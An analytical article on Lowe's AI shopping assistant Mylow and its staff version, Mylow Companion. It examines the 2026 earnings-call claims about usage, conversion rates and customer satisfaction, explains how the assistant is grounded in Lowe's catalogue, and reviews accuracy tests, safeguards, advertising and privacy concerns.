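# Lowe's AI assistant Mylow: 25 million questions and a threefold conversion rate

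## What Lowe's announced in August 2026

Mylow is an AI assistant on the website of Lowe's, a large US chain of home improvement stores. A shopper types a question, about a leaking faucet for instance, and Mylow answers with instructions and products to buy. On 19 August 2026, Marvin Ellison, the company's chairman and chief executive, told stock analysts on a conference call that Mylow had handled over 25 million questions since its launch. He also said that online customers who use it buy at three times the rate of those who don't.

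The two figures cover different groups of people. In the transcript on Lowe's corporate website, LSEG StreetEvents' *Q2 2026 Lowe's Companies Inc Earnings Call* (2026), Ellison's first statement is that Mylow "has supported over 25 million questions from customers and associates". Associates are Lowe's store employees, who have their own version, Mylow Companion, which runs on the same technology. Ellison gave a single total for the two versions, and nothing he said on the call shows whether shoppers or employees asked most of the questions. The total goes back to Mylow's launch in the spring of 2025, so it covers well over a year rather than just the quarter he was reporting on.

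His second, narrower statement is that the conversion rate for Mylow users is "triple that of customers who do not use the tool". The conversion rate is the share of online visits that end in a purchase, or of online visitors who make one. The comparison covers only online customers, so it excludes employees who consult Companion and, on the natural reading, anyone who paid at a checkout in a store. Ellison did not say how much of a conversation counts as using Mylow, or which months the comparison covers.

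Ellison repeated both figures more loosely later in the call, when Gregory Melich, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore, asked what was driving the growth in online sales. He said, in part, that Mylow had taken "roughly 25 million questions" and that shoppers who engage with it "convert at 3 times greater than customers that don't". Taken literally, "3 times greater" would mean four times as high. This looks like a slip of speech, because he said "triple" in his prepared remarks and OpenAI (2026), which makes ChatGPT and the models Mylow runs on, later gave the figure as three times the rate.

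Ellison also took the threefold rate as support for the idea that a well-designed "agentic AI experience" can be "a clear driver" of what people decide to buy. "Agentic" is industry jargon for software that carries out steps on its own, and it may slightly overstate what Mylow does, since OpenAI calls the product a conversational advisor. "Driver" is a more important claim, because it implies that some people buy because they talked to Mylow and would otherwise have left with nothing. The 25 million questions and the threefold rate describe what people did, and the rate can't establish cause by itself, since shoppers decide for themselves whether to open the assistant.

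Press reports tended to present the figure together with the conclusion that Mylow increased sales. PYMNTS's *Lowe’s AI Assistant Turns Questions Into Sales* (2026) makes that causal claim in its title. Retail TouchPoints' *Lowe’s Q2 2026 Earnings* (2026) attributes the rise in online sales "in part" to Mylow. That is fair to Ellison, who told Melich that Mylow was among several things "playing a huge role", after first naming more visitors, better tools for picturing a product at home, and free and same-day delivery. In September, OpenAI put "3x" near the top of a customer story, under the word "Results", and credited the earnings call. The figure has appeared in many places, but it always traces back to Ellison's remarks, and nobody who repeated it measured it again.

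### A retailer of projects

Lowe's had 1,761 stores on 31 July 2026, with an average of 111,000 square feet of selling space, according to the quarterly report that OpenCapital reproduces. In the three months to that date, sales were $26.0 billion, and customers made 219 million purchases averaging $107.90. OpenAI says Lowe's has roughly 300,000 associates.

Ellison said do-it-yourself customers account for more than 60% of the business. The other main group is professional contractors, whom the company calls "Pros." Small and medium-sized firms accounted for that group's growth in the quarter. Lowe's also arranges installation for customers who would rather hire someone. In 2025 it bought Foundation Building Materials and Artisan Design Group, partly to win more business from larger contractors.

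In August 2026, the do-it-yourself side of Lowe's business was the weak one, as homeowners put off optional projects. On the day of the call, Lowe's lowered its forecast of adjusted earnings to about $12.25 a share, the bottom of its previous range, in an earnings release carried by tED Magazine (2026). Mylow and online sales, which rose 15.7% from a year earlier, were among the bright spots in what Customer Experience Dive (2026) called an otherwise disappointing quarter.

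In OpenAI's customer story, Seemantini Godbole, who heads technology and AI at Lowe's, makes the case for an assistant that gives advice. She says shoppers can return a t-shirt that doesn't fit, but renovating a kitchen or replacing the floors is expensive, and people need expertise to feel confident before they decide.

Projects also start differently from most shopping. Joe Cano, who runs the company's digital commerce, says in the same story that most people come to the site with a problem and no particular product in mind. They want to hang shelves, or they need paint durable enough for a home with three children. An ordinary search box doesn't help them much, because it works best for people who already know a product's name. Someone hanging shelves may not know that a plaster wall needs anchors, let alone which kind.

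Customers in a store can ask an associate, but some Lowe's stores are as large as 130,000 square feet and carry tens of thousands of products, and no employee knows all of them. Online shoppers have traditionally had nobody to ask. Chandhu Nair, a Lowe's technology executive, told OpenAI in an interview that using Mylow was "like having a red-vested associate in your pocket", referring to the vests that store staff wear. Cano adds that ChatGPT has led customers to expect to describe a project in their own words and get an expert answer at any hour.

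Mylow also gives Lowe's a chance to sell more, because a project usually takes several products. Someone repairing a faucet may need a new cartridge, a wrench and a roll of plumber's tape, and an assistant could suggest all three. PYMNTS sees Lowe's and its rival Home Depot, which has a similar assistant, as expecting to gain more from filling customers' carts than from answering their questions.

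Godbole, Cano and Nair all made their comments on the website of the company that supplies the models, where they were unlikely to meet scepticism, but their reasoning depends little on their authority. People do abandon projects they don't understand, and a retailer that could talk a few of them through the job would presumably sell more. On the call, Ellison gave no figure for how many people Mylow helps this way beyond the threefold conversion rate.

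### From launch to the August call

Lowe's opened Mylow to customers on 5 March 2025. *Meet Mylow* (2025) billed it as the first AI-powered virtual home improvement assistant and said Lowe's had developed it with OpenAI. Mylow combines Lowe's own project advice with OpenAI's large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language. At first it worked only in a web browser, on a computer or a phone. Lowe's promised to add voice and bring Mylow to its mobile app later that year.

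At launch, customers could reach it through a page devoted to the assistant or as members of the company's loyalty programme, MyLowe's Rewards. The programme is separate from Mylow, despite the similar name, and had more than 30 million members by August 2026. William Boltz, who heads merchandising, said on the call that members shop more often than other customers and spend more per visit.

The staff version followed two months later, on 5 May 2025. Lowe's said in its press release, published by Retail IT Insights as *Lowe's Deploys First At-Scale AI Assistant For Retail Associates* (2025), that Mylow Companion was meant to improve customer service and get new employees up to speed faster. Retail TouchPoints' *Lowe’s Deploys AI-Powered Assistant for Associates Chainwide* (2025) reports that the company launched it in all of its more than 1,700 stores. Employees use it on the handheld devices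 they already carry, and can speak a question instead of typing it. Lowe's built it on the same foundation as the customer version, which helps explain why Ellison could later combine the questions from both into one total.

Ellison had made a similar claim in November 2025, when he said that the conversion rate "more than doubles" among customers who engage with Mylow online. He called this "clear evidence that AI is simplifying decision-making and driving sales" (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). In August 2026 the reported ratio was higher, but the wording was more cautious, saying only that a good assistant "can be" a driver. The August wording is more defensible, though the difference between two scripted sentences may not mean much.

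The August call covered the quarter that ended on 31 July 2026. Lowe's calls this the second quarter of fiscal 2026, but some data services label it "Q2 2027", after the calendar year in which the fiscal year ends.

### Conversion rate, comparable sales and basis points

Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop's website without using its assistant, and 20 of them buy something. Their conversion rate is 2%. If another 1,000 people use the assistant and 60 of them buy something, their conversion rate is 6%, which is three times as high. Ellison gave only the ratio between Lowe's two rates, so they could be 1% and 3%, for example, or 5% and 15%.

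Retailers use comparable sales to try to separate growth in their existing business from growth that comes from opening stores or acquiring other businesses. If a chain's established stores sold $100 million of goods last year and $101 million this year, and a new store sold $9 million, total sales grew by 10% but comparable sales grew by only 1%.

Lowe's includes a store in comparable sales once it has been open for longer than 13 months and removes it in the month the company announces its closure. It typically includes an acquired business after owning it for 12 months. Online sales also count, so anything Mylow adds to them should show up in this figure.

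In the quarter to July 2026, Lowe's total sales rose 8.3%, but comparable sales rose only 0.2%. The gap comes mostly from the acquisitions. Sales outside the main retail segment went from $138 million to $1.94 billion in a year, while sales in the retail segment grew by less than 1%. Reading the Mylow news alongside the 8.3% figure would therefore give a misleading impression of how the stores and the website were doing.

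Lowe's gross margin, the share of sales left after paying for the goods, fell 77 basis points over the year, from 33.81% to 33.04%. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point.

Lowe's online sales added about 195 basis points to comparable sales growth in the quarter, compared with about 85 a year earlier. Total comparable sales grew only 0.2%, so the rest of the comparable business must have reduced growth by roughly 175 basis points. In the following quarter, online sales rose 17.4% and comparable sales rose 1.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lowe's Q3 2026 EPS Beat Gets a Tariff Refund Boost* (2026). Ellison did not say on the August call how many of the 195 basis points he attributed to Mylow.

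## How Mylow turns a question into advice and products

In *Why Shoppers Should Download The Lowe's App Before Their Next Visit*, Ahmed (2026) found Mylow in the app's main navigation bar in November 2026. On the website, customers open it with a chat button. Modern Retail's *Lowe’s wants to do more with AI shopping in 2026* (2025) quotes Tim Glomb, an executive at the marketing firm Wunderkind, who had used Mylow and thought Lowe's shouldn't leave it "buried in the app".

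In Retail TouchPoints' *Why Users of Lowe's AI-Powered Mylow App Convert 2X More*, Joe Cano of Lowe's says a partnership lets anyone who types "Lowe's" into Google ask Mylow questions there. Mylow takes questions by voice or text, in English or Spanish, according to Retail Dive. In 2025 customers had to join Lowe's free loyalty programme before they could use Mylow, according to SlashGear's *Yes, Lowe's Now Has An AI Assistant*. It is unclear whether Lowe's still requires this.

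### From a dripping faucet to a cart

BizTech's *NVIDIA GTC 25* (2025) uses the example of a leaking faucet to illustrate a talk by Lowe's executive Chandhu Nair. He gave the talk at a conference held by the chipmaker NVIDIA, about two weeks after Mylow's launch. In the example, a customer who isn't handy tells Mylow about the leak. Mylow replies with steps for tracing and fixing it, instructional videos and links to the products needed. It also suggests further questions, such as how to prevent leaks. The customer follows the steps, finds that an O-ring (a small rubber seal) has worn out, and drives to the store for a new one.

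To produce that reply, the software first has to work out what kind of help the customer wants. A customer who writes "My faucet is leaking" hasn't made a request, but a language model can infer that the job is a repair and that the customer would probably rather not buy a new faucet. It can't infer the brand, or whether the water is coming from the spout or the base, and the right fix may depend on both.

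OpenAI and NVIDIA don't mention in their accounts of Mylow whether it asks customers for more details, as a plumber would. Any modern language model can do this, and Lowe's may well instruct Mylow to. Customers can also volunteer some details. SlashGear notes that they can add a zip code to get recommendations for their area. In OpenAI's *Lowe's leverages AI to power home improvement retail* (2025), Nair says that when someone asks for mulch, AI can suggest a type that suits the local climate. In April 2025, Clement (2025), in *I Tried New AI Project Planning Tools From The Home Depot*, found that the box took questions of less than 150 characters, which left little room to elaborate. None of these accounts mentions a budget.

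Mylow then gathers material for the answer from the product catalogue and Lowe's own how-to content, which covers jobs like carpet removal, plumbing repairs and tile installation, Modern Retail reports. It also looks up which products are available and where, according to NVIDIA's *Lowe’s Enhances Customer Experience With Gen AI and Digital Twins*. The language model uses this material to write the steps, and Mylow adds links to the products.

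Customers can then choose delivery or store pickup, and Cano says they can also buy through Mylow. Those who prefer to shop in person can use the app to check that the store has the item and find its aisle and bay number, as Ahmed describes.

Some questions also need a calculation. Ahmed mentions a Mylow tool called "Mulch Me Now" that estimates how much mulch a yard needs. Lowe's added it because it had noticed that shoppers often buy too much or too little. Covering a 200-square-foot flower bed 3 inches (0.25 feet) deep takes 200 × 0.25 = 50 cubic feet of mulch, or 25 bags of 2 cubic feet each. Developers usually use ordinary code for calculations like this and have the language model collect the measurements. Lowe's may do the same.

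### Language models and grounding

A large language model works by predicting what comes next in a text. After "To stop a faucet dripping, first turn off the", it gives a high probability to "water". It can write a page of instructions by adding one word or fragment at a time. It tends to do well on faucets because people have written so much about them. But it can't learn from training how many O-rings a particular store has this afternoon, or their price, because nobody had written those facts down when OpenAI trained the model.

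The usual remedy is grounding, in which the retailer's software looks up the facts and passes them to the model along with the question. Engineers often do this with retrieval-augmented generation. The software typically converts each passage of the how-to guides into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software converts that too and picks out the passages whose numbers are closest. "My tap won't stop dripping" and "Replacing a worn faucet cartridge" share no words, but their embeddings should be close together. Prices and stock come from a database. The software then puts all this into the text it sends to the model, usually with an instruction to base the answer on it.

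NVIDIA, which supplies Lowe's with other software and chips, confirms this outline in an undated customer story. It says Lowe's uses retrieval-augmented generation to give customers real-time details of product availability and location, and OpenAI models "fine-tuned" on Lowe's own data. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, which can teach it the company's style and the usual format of an answer. It can't keep the model up to date on stock, which changes by the hour. NVIDIA calls the arrangement a "hybrid approach" but doesn't say what the other part is.

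In its two accounts of Mylow, OpenAI describes grounding in Lowe's expertise but doesn't mention fine-tuning, so NVIDIA is the only source for that detail. Neither supplier explains how Mylow chooses between two products that would both do the job. The omission matters because a retailer has an obvious stake in that choice.

Mylow's design is fairly standard. Amazon describes its own shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping (called Rufus until May 2026), as a set of language models that draw on its catalogue, customer reviews, customers' questions and answers, and the web. The assistant also uses each customer's past shopping activity.

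OpenAI supplies Mylow's models through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send text to another's and get text back. Lowe's supplies the facts, the product links and the page, and limits what Mylow may discuss. Modern Retail's description of Mylow as "powered by ChatGPT" is slightly imprecise, since customers aren't using the ChatGPT app. OpenAI doesn't name the model. Lowe's can presumably switch to a newer one at any time, which would change the answers even if the page looked the same, so any test of Mylow can go out of date quickly.

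### How this differs from a search box

A traditional site search uses an index like the one at the back of a book. For each word, the index lists the products whose titles or descriptions contain it. A search for "leaking faucet" will mostly bring up faucets and miss the O-ring that could fix the leak, because its description doesn't mention leaks.

Large retailers' keyword search engines also handle synonyms and learn from what people click on. Keyword search is fast, shows everything that matches, and can't invent a product. A contractor who wants forty sheets of a particular drywall has little use for a conversation. Nair told Retail Dive that professional customers mostly care about large quantities and on-time delivery to the job site, and that Lowe's is tailoring its tools to those needs.

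On its page about Mylow, Lowe's invites customers to use the assistant as an "AI-powered shopping search engine", for example to find a fridge that the company can deliver and install the next day. The two methods also overlap because a grounded assistant has to search before it can answer. Cano told Retail TouchPoints that some Mylow queries return no results. If many customers ask the same unanswered question, his team makes new how-to content about it. A language model on its own almost always writes something, so an empty result suggests that Mylow can stop when its search finds nothing, which would be a useful safeguard if it works reliably.

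### Pictures of rooms

Lowe's has added picture tools for projects that are hard to put into words. Cano says customers can upload a photo of their bathroom and try different tiles, mirrors, vanities and toilets in it. Mylow collects the choices in a portfolio that customers can show to a designer in a store. They can also describe a kitchen they would like, perhaps with light wood cabinets and stone countertops, and get pictures of it from Google's image generator, Nano Banana, which Mylow uses alongside OpenAI's technology.

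Neelima Sharma, who runs e-commerce at Lowe's, told the retail trade association NRF (2025) that the kitchen service also works from customers' own photos and produces 3D renderings. She said people usually start with simple requests and bring Mylow larger projects as they gain confidence. The Lowe's app has a separate photo tool, Style Your Space, which suggests styles and products for a room.

An image generator can make a plausible picture of a room, but the picture isn't enough to plan the work. The vanity it shows may only resemble one that Lowe's sells, and a photo doesn't reliably show whether the wall has room for a 36-inch cabinet or where the drain comes out. Putting real catalogue items into the picture solves the first problem but not the second. In Cano's account, the customer takes the portfolio to a designer, who can check stock and find a contractor. The designer would also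 need to measure the room.

### Where the answer can go wrong

The week Mylow launched, Marketplace's *Home improvement stores are adding AI to assist with your DIY* (2025) warned that the new assistants from Lowe's and Home Depot were still prone to errors. Theresa Clement tested both a month later for the home improvement site Bob Vila. She and her husband Mark, remodelers with 25 years of experience, asked each assistant what they would need to stain a wood deck, paint an exterior door, replace a bathroom faucet and install crown molding. They compared the replies with the steps they would put in their own how-to article.

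Clement found Mylow clearer and more helpful than Home Depot's assistant, Magic Apron. Mylow's steps were incomplete, though not wrong. Neither assistant estimated how long a job would take, explained the reasons for the steps or linked to advice on using the tools. She would recommend both assistants as a starting point, alongside other research. The test was small, with four questions and no scores, and the judges knew which assistant they were judging. Lowe's has also added a lot to Mylow since. The test is still better evidence about accuracy than NVIDIA's figure that 98% of customer reactions to Mylow were neutral or positive. That figure combines neutral and positive reactions, and if Lowe's collects them at the end of a chat, as is common, customers respond before they have tried the advice.

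An assistant's advice can go wrong because of how the customer words the question. Even a perfect guide to replacing a faucet cartridge won't help if the water under the sink is coming from a supply hose, and customers who know little about plumbing are the most likely to describe the problem badly. Small changes in wording can also matter. In July 2026 the Center for Law and the Economy, a research group co-founded by former US Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, published a test of Amazon's and Walmart's assistants. PPC Land reports that when researchers asked Amazon's assistant for boots "made in the USA", it replied that it had no access to that information, but when they asked for products "in the USA", it listed American-made ones. Walmart's assistant was inconsistent in a similar way. The test didn't cover Mylow, and product origin is an unusual subject, but customers who get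 no useful answer rarely think to try a slightly different wording.

Mylow can get a fact wrong even when it interprets the question correctly. If the catalogue record for a faucet lacks a thread size, a language model may supply one that sounds right, an error called hallucination. The British consumer group Which? found inaccuracies in all the general chatbots it tested, and ChatGPT had the second-lowest score. Those chatbots had no retailer's catalogue to work from, so the result is only a rough guide to Mylow. Nair told Modern Retail that Lowe's has a process to control hallucinations and takes advice from suppliers such as OpenAI and Google, but he didn't explain the process or give an error rate (*Lowe's is fighting to prevent AI agent overload*, 2026).

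Grounding can't correct a mistake in the catalogue. The Center for Law and the Economy also asked the assistants about products whose titles advertised American manufacture but whose specifications listed an imported origin. Digital Citizen's *Study Claims Amazon and Walmart AI Assistants Fail to Warn Shoppers* reports that the assistants could recognise the contradiction but often didn't warn shoppers about it. A faucet description with the wrong connection size could cause a similar problem, which the customer would discover during installation.

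BizTech describes a customer who diagnoses a worn O-ring with Mylow's help but can't find the specific one that fits at the store. The magazine uses this to introduce another Lowe's project, which uses cameras to send an employee to help. The example also illustrates a limit of general advice. O-rings differ in diameter and thickness, so "replace the O-ring" is correct but doesn't tell the customer which one to buy.

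Clement's test shows that product links can be wrong even when the advice is fine. Magic Apron recommended plumber's tape, but its link included metal straps for hanging pipes. Its link for a wrench included a 16-inch tool that ironworkers use on skyscrapers. Mylow avoided mistakes like these, and its products suited each project, but it suggested a sander for the deck without sanding pads, and paint rollers without a frame or tray. Eight months later, however, Glomb praised Mylow for recommending things people forget. Lowe's may have improved Mylow by then, or Glomb may have asked about different projects.

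Clement didn't ask about electrical or gas work, where bad advice can injure or kill someone. The closest her test came to a hazard was rinsing a deck. Magic Apron suggested a hose or a pressure washer but gave no advice on using the washer, which can ruin the wood if a beginner handles it. Mylow suggested only a hose, which was safer, but that is little evidence of how it handles questions about wiring.

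Lowe's main stated safeguard is NeMo Guardrails, a set of filters from NVIDIA. NVIDIA says the filters screen both what users type and what the model writes. They can block harmful content, keep a conversation to approved topics and detect attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. In NVIDIA's announcement about the software, Nair says it helps make AI answers "safe, secure and reliable". He was talking about tools for store employees, but NVIDIA says in a customer story that Mylow uses the filters too. In its privacy statement, Lowe's gives taxes and health as examples of subjects Mylow can't handle.

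Filters of this kind are good at catching questions about politics but less suited to catching a wrong instruction about a circuit breaker, because the instruction is on topic and polite. To catch such errors, Lowe's would need tradespeople to check the answers, or a firm rule that sends certain questions to an electrician. Digital Commerce 360 reports that Lowe's tests AI tools and tracks their performance before release in a development environment called AI Foundry. It is unclear how many of those tests involve gas lines.

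Legally, the customer carries most of the risk. In its *Terms and Conditions of Use* (2025), which took effect the day after Mylow's launch and may have changed since, Lowe's accepts no liability for errors or for "the outcome of any project". It urges people to consult a licensed professional if in doubt. The clause covers the whole website and addresses "the reader", which suggests Lowe's wrote it with how-to articles in mind. The advice to consult a professional helps only customers who know enough to have doubts, and confident instructions may make them less likely to question what they read.

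NVIDIA describes Mylow's availability data as accurate and real-time, while Lowe's declines in its terms to guarantee prices, specifications or availability, and reserves the right to cancel an order if the information was wrong. Both can be true, because even the latest stock count can include an O-ring that someone stole or left in the wrong aisle. Lowe's also warns that online and store prices may differ, so a customer who takes Mylow's list to the store may pay a different total.

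### Whose interest the answers serve

Before her test, Clement wondered whether the assistants were just sales tools "disguised as help". Mylow is certainly a sales tool. It recommends what Lowe's sells, potentially including goods from outside companies that sell through the Lowe's website. If a rival has a better or cheaper cartridge, Lowe's has no commercial reason to have Mylow mention it. Rallies' *Walmart’s Sparky Delivers Transaction-Ready Precision but Lacks Assortment Breadth* summarises a test of five AI shopping tools by the research firm Bernstein, which found the same trade-off elsewhere. Retailers' own assistants gave precise results but only for products the retailer stocked, while general chatbots struggled without catalogues and current prices.

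Store employees have the same limitation, and most customers understand it. The harder cases are those where the honest answer earns Lowe's less. A new O-ring costs far less than a new faucet, and sometimes the customer only needs to tighten a nut. An assistant that steered people towards replacement would raise sales without giving a plainly false answer.

Clement's test showed no sign that Mylow did this, and she complained that it recommended too few products. "Mulch Me Now" also suggests otherwise, since part of its purpose is to stop people buying more than they need. Cano told Modern Retail that Lowe's wanted to base recommendations on customer ratings, but he told Retail TouchPoints that the company aims to capture as many purchases as it can from customers who are ready to buy. These aims don't necessarily conflict, but an outsider can't tell which one shaped a list of three faucets.

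Advertising would complicate matters further. PYMNTS's *Rufus and Sparky Turn Amazon and Walmart Into Holiday Rivals* reports that Amazon and Walmart already put sponsored prompts in their assistants. On a page of search results, a shopper can skip a marked ad and look at the next forty items. An assistant may offer only two or three suggestions, in the same helpful tone as its safety advice, so a paid place among them is worth more to a brand and is harder for the customer to disregard.

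There is no public evidence so far that Lowe's sells places in Mylow's answers, but it does have an advertising business. Lowe's says in its privacy statement that a partner brand can describe the audience it wants, and Lowe's then shows the brand's ads to suitable customers on its website or elsewhere. Jen Wilson, the executive in charge of that business, also took over the website and its marketplace of outside sellers in September 2026, according to *Why Lowe's chief marketer Jen Wilson added digital commerce to her portfolio* (Kelly, 2026). Having one executive run both the ads and the shop is fairly common in retail, but it makes clear labelling more important if ads come to Mylow.

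### What Lowe's does with the conversation

A customer who asks Mylow about a faucet may mention things they might not type into a search box, such as that the house is old, that they rent, or that they can't afford a plumber. Lowe's says in its privacy statement that Mylow has filters to block sensitive information, but still advises customers not to enter anything personal or confidential. It also says that "trusted partners" may process what customers share. The passage on Mylow doesn't name these partners, though OpenAI must be among them if its models write the answers. Elsewhere in the statement, Lowe's says that its service providers may use customers' information only to provide those services, not for their own marketing.

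Lowe's says the information it collects from visitors to its website includes chat messages, and that it uses this information for analytics and marketing as well as to help customers. That passage doesn't exempt Mylow, so a conversation about a nursery might lead to ads for paint. Customers can opt out of targeted advertising.

When someone uploads a picture to search for a product, Lowe's promises to store it only for that search. That promise may not cover a photo of a whole bathroom, which shows much more of a person's life. The 2025 terms give Lowe's a "worldwide, perpetual, irrevocable license" to use text, images and instructions that people enter on the site. Companies often write such clauses broadly to protect themselves, and Lowe's may never use a customer's photo in a surprising way, but the terms seem to allow it.

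Nair told OpenAI that Lowe's wants to personalise its recommendations "without being invasive" and to be open with customers about how it uses their data. Personalisation could help the person with the leak. If Lowe's has a record of the faucet they bought, Mylow could in principle name the exact O-ring, a more specific answer than BizTech's customer got.

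## How store staff use Mylow Companion

Mylow Companion gives store employees product details, project advice and stock information on their handheld devices, according to Retail IT Insights (2025). Customers talk only to the employee, who decides what to pass on and can catch a bad answer. Online shoppers don't get this check when they use Mylow.

### A question in the paint aisle

OpenAI gives the example of a customer who is painting a living room and wants a finish that's easy to clean. The associate can speak or type the question into Companion, which bases its answer on Lowe's project knowledge, much as Mylow does online. The associate then talks through the options with the customer without leaving the aisle.

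A good answer would probably mention satin or semi-gloss paint, because shinier finishes are generally easier to wipe, though they also show dents and bumps. An associate who knows this can ask about the walls' condition and, if they are rough, suggest a flatter paint that still washes well. Companion can account for the condition of the walls only if someone mentions it, so the associate's follow-up questions matter as much as the first one.

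Que Vance, who runs the stores, gives OpenAI the harder example of a customer who needs to replace a hose bib (an outdoor tap) when the plumbing expert isn't there. In the past, he says, "you'd have three people spending 30 minutes trying to help", and now one associate can do it in minutes. That would save nearly an hour and a half of staff time. He presumably picked an extreme case, since most questions in a hardware store never needed three people.

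The hose bib example also shows a weakness in relying on associates to check Companion's answers. An associate from the garden department who needs Companion's help may not notice if it suggests a tap with the wrong connection for the customer's pipe. Someone who has sold plumbing parts for ten years would notice, but has little need to ask.

### Who uses it, and how much

From the start, associates could dictate questions to Companion, such as which fertilizer works best for Bermuda grass, Retail TouchPoints reported. Over the following year, Lowe's added a feature called "voice detect" and let associates ask questions and get answers in Spanish, Joseph McFarland, then head of stores, said in May 2026 (LSEG, *Q1 2026 Lowe's Companies Inc Earnings Call*, 2026). By September 2026, nearly half of all interactions with Companion were spoken, according to OpenAI. Speaking makes sense for staff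 who may have their hands full, though a noisy aisle probably makes dictation harder.

OpenAI's figure of roughly 300,000 associates with access to Companion seems to cover Lowe's whole workforce. In a press release about another tool, Lowe's (2026) gives the same approximate headcount for a business that has 540 branches and 120 distribution centres as well as its stores. Some of the 300,000 therefore probably work in warehouses and seldom meet a customer.

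OpenAI, citing Lowe's internal usage patterns, says newer associates use Companion frequently and experienced ones use it for questions outside their usual departments. It gives no numbers for either group. At launch, Lowe's technology chief, Seemantini Godbole, described the tool as being for associates with "five weeks or five years" in the job, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Lowe’s unveils Mylow Companion, an AI app for employees*. Ellison said in May 2026 that the longest-serving staff had taken to it, although Lowe's had not been sure they would because they already had a high level of technical skill.

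Associates had asked Companion more than 5 million questions by May 2026, about a year after the launch. Spread over 300,000 people, that is around 17 questions each, or one every three weeks. The average for people who work on the sales floor must be higher. In August, McFarland told analysts that more associates were using Companion every day, according to LSEG StreetEvents. Godbole told OpenAI that if each associate asked one question a day, that would make 300,000 questions, and said, "That's how we measure success now." The first-year average was far below that rate.

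A daily question count is a doubtful measure of success, though it's easy to collect. An associate who asks three times because the first two answers were useless adds three to the total. If store managers press staff to reach a number, the count will also become a less reliable sign of whether staff find the tool helpful.

### From a contractor's list to a quote

Professional contractors often arrive with a list of materials and want a price for all of it. Lowe's has a separate AI tool for this, called Material Lists, which it announced in May 2026. The list can be a photo, a handwritten note, a PDF or a spreadsheet, in English or Spanish. The tool matches each line to a SKU, the retailer's code for a product, and an associate can then turn the result into a quote.

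Suppose a contractor has scribbled "20 studs 8 ft, 6 sheets 1/2 drywall, box 3 in screws". The software has to read the handwriting, split the line into three items with quantities, and choose products that the note doesn't fully specify. Half-inch drywall comes in several lengths and in a moisture-resistant version for bathrooms, and the screws could be for decks or for framing. Someone has to ask the contractor which he meant, or check the draft, before Lowe's delivers the order.

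McFarland said on the May call that preparing such quotes by hand "could take days" and that the tool had cut this "from days to minutes". Lowe's likewise says the tool produces quotes in minutes, with less typing, but doesn't give an average time before or after, an error rate or a number of quotes. "Days" probably refers to the contractor's wait, since a list might sit at the contractors' desk while the associate served other people. If the typing itself took an hour, the tool saves Lowe's up to an hour of labour and the contractor perhaps two days. The contractor may care more about the wait, because he often can't give his own client a price until he has one from Lowe's.

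The announcement also mentions Blueprint Takeoffs, a tool that works out the list itself from the building plans. *Lowe's AI Agent Is Driving Higher Online Conversion as Pro Tools Expand*, from Distribution Strategy Group, a trade publication for wholesalers, argues that quoting has traditionally depended on sales representatives and contractors' desks, and that its readers should see these tools as competition. The article seems right about the direction of change. Of the tools Lowe's has given its store staff, Material Lists has the clearest link to labour costs, because it takes over a clerical task that someone was already doing. Companion mostly helps with conversations, which still need a person.

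### The 200-basis-point rise in satisfaction

Lowe's main evidence that Companion improves service is a figure Ellison first gave in November 2025. When associates use it to help customers in stores, he said, "we're seeing customer satisfaction scores increase 200 basis points" (AlphaStreet's *Lowe’s Companies, Inc (LOW) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025)). That is two percentage points, so a score of 80% would become 82%. Customer Experience Dive reported the rise imprecisely as "2%", which would take the same score only to 81.6%.

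He didn't give the score or say how Lowe's calculates it. If it is the percentage of customers who say they are satisfied, Companion is associated with two more satisfied customers in every hundred. If Companion caused that gain, it would be worth having in a chain that handles more than 200 million purchases a quarter.

Ellison repeated the figure of 200 basis points in May 2026, and OpenAI repeated it in September. It hadn't changed, even though Lowe's had meanwhile added the new voice feature and Spanish, and more associates were using the tool. The effect may have been very steady, or Lowe's may have measured it once, in 2025, and quoted that result ever since.

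The bigger problem is that Ellison never said which customers he was comparing. His wording suggests that one group is customers whose associate used Companion. The other could be customers whose associate answered without it, or all other shoppers in the store, including those who found no one to ask. Those two comparisons could give very different results.

This alone could produce a gap in satisfaction even if Companion had no effect. Suppose 80% of customers who speak to an associate leave satisfied, compared with 70% of those who don't. If a fifth of the comparison group never spoke to an associate, that group would score 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78%. Customers whose associate used Companion all spoke to one, so they would score 80%, which is 200 basis points higher.

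Even if every customer in the comparison spoke to an associate, the two groups could differ. Associates who look things up may be more conscientious, and their customers may have been happier before Companion existed. Associates may also look things up mostly when the store is quiet and they have more time to help. But people tend to consult a tool when a question is hard, and customers with hard questions are more likely to leave without a solution. This would lower the measured effect, so the true effect could be larger than two points, although a figure that a company selects for investors is more likely to be too high.

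It is also unclear how Lowe's knows which customers Companion helped. Shops commonly invite customers to surveys through the receipt, which doesn't show whether an associate used Companion. Lowe's could ask about this in the survey, or compare stores where staff use Companion a lot with stores where they rarely do. But in that comparison, a good manager could easily be the reason for both the heavy use and the happy customers.

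A comparison over time would also be hard to interpret, because Companion wasn't the only thing that changed. On the same November call, McFarland said new training programmes were making associates more knowledgeable and better at selling. He reported that staff engagement had improved in the annual survey, which 95% of associates completed. He credited "better trained and highly engaged associates" with the rise in customer satisfaction among homeowners and contractors. He had mentioned Companion as a support for staff just before, so his account doesn't contradict Ellison's, but it leaves training, engagement and Companion as possible causes of the same improvement.

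Lowe's could have separated them by giving Companion to some stores a few months before others. It launched Companion everywhere at once, so it lost that comparison unless it had run a trial beforehand. It could still have staggered later additions, such as Spanish, and compared stores that had them with stores that were waiting.

### What better-designed studies found

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, measured the effect of an AI assistant that a software company introduced in stages. The company's customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered small businesses' technical questions by text chat. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The study used data on 5,172 agents, some of whom got the assistant months before others. It compared the change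 in agents' work after they got the assistant with the change over the same weeks among agents who didn't yet have it. This removes the effect of anything all the agents experienced, such as a new product or a busy season.

With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more, while the best and most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. This is probably because the developers had trained the software on past chats to favour the kind of answers that the best agents gave. Beginners could pick up those agents' habits from its suggestions, but experts had little to learn from them and may even have found them distracting.

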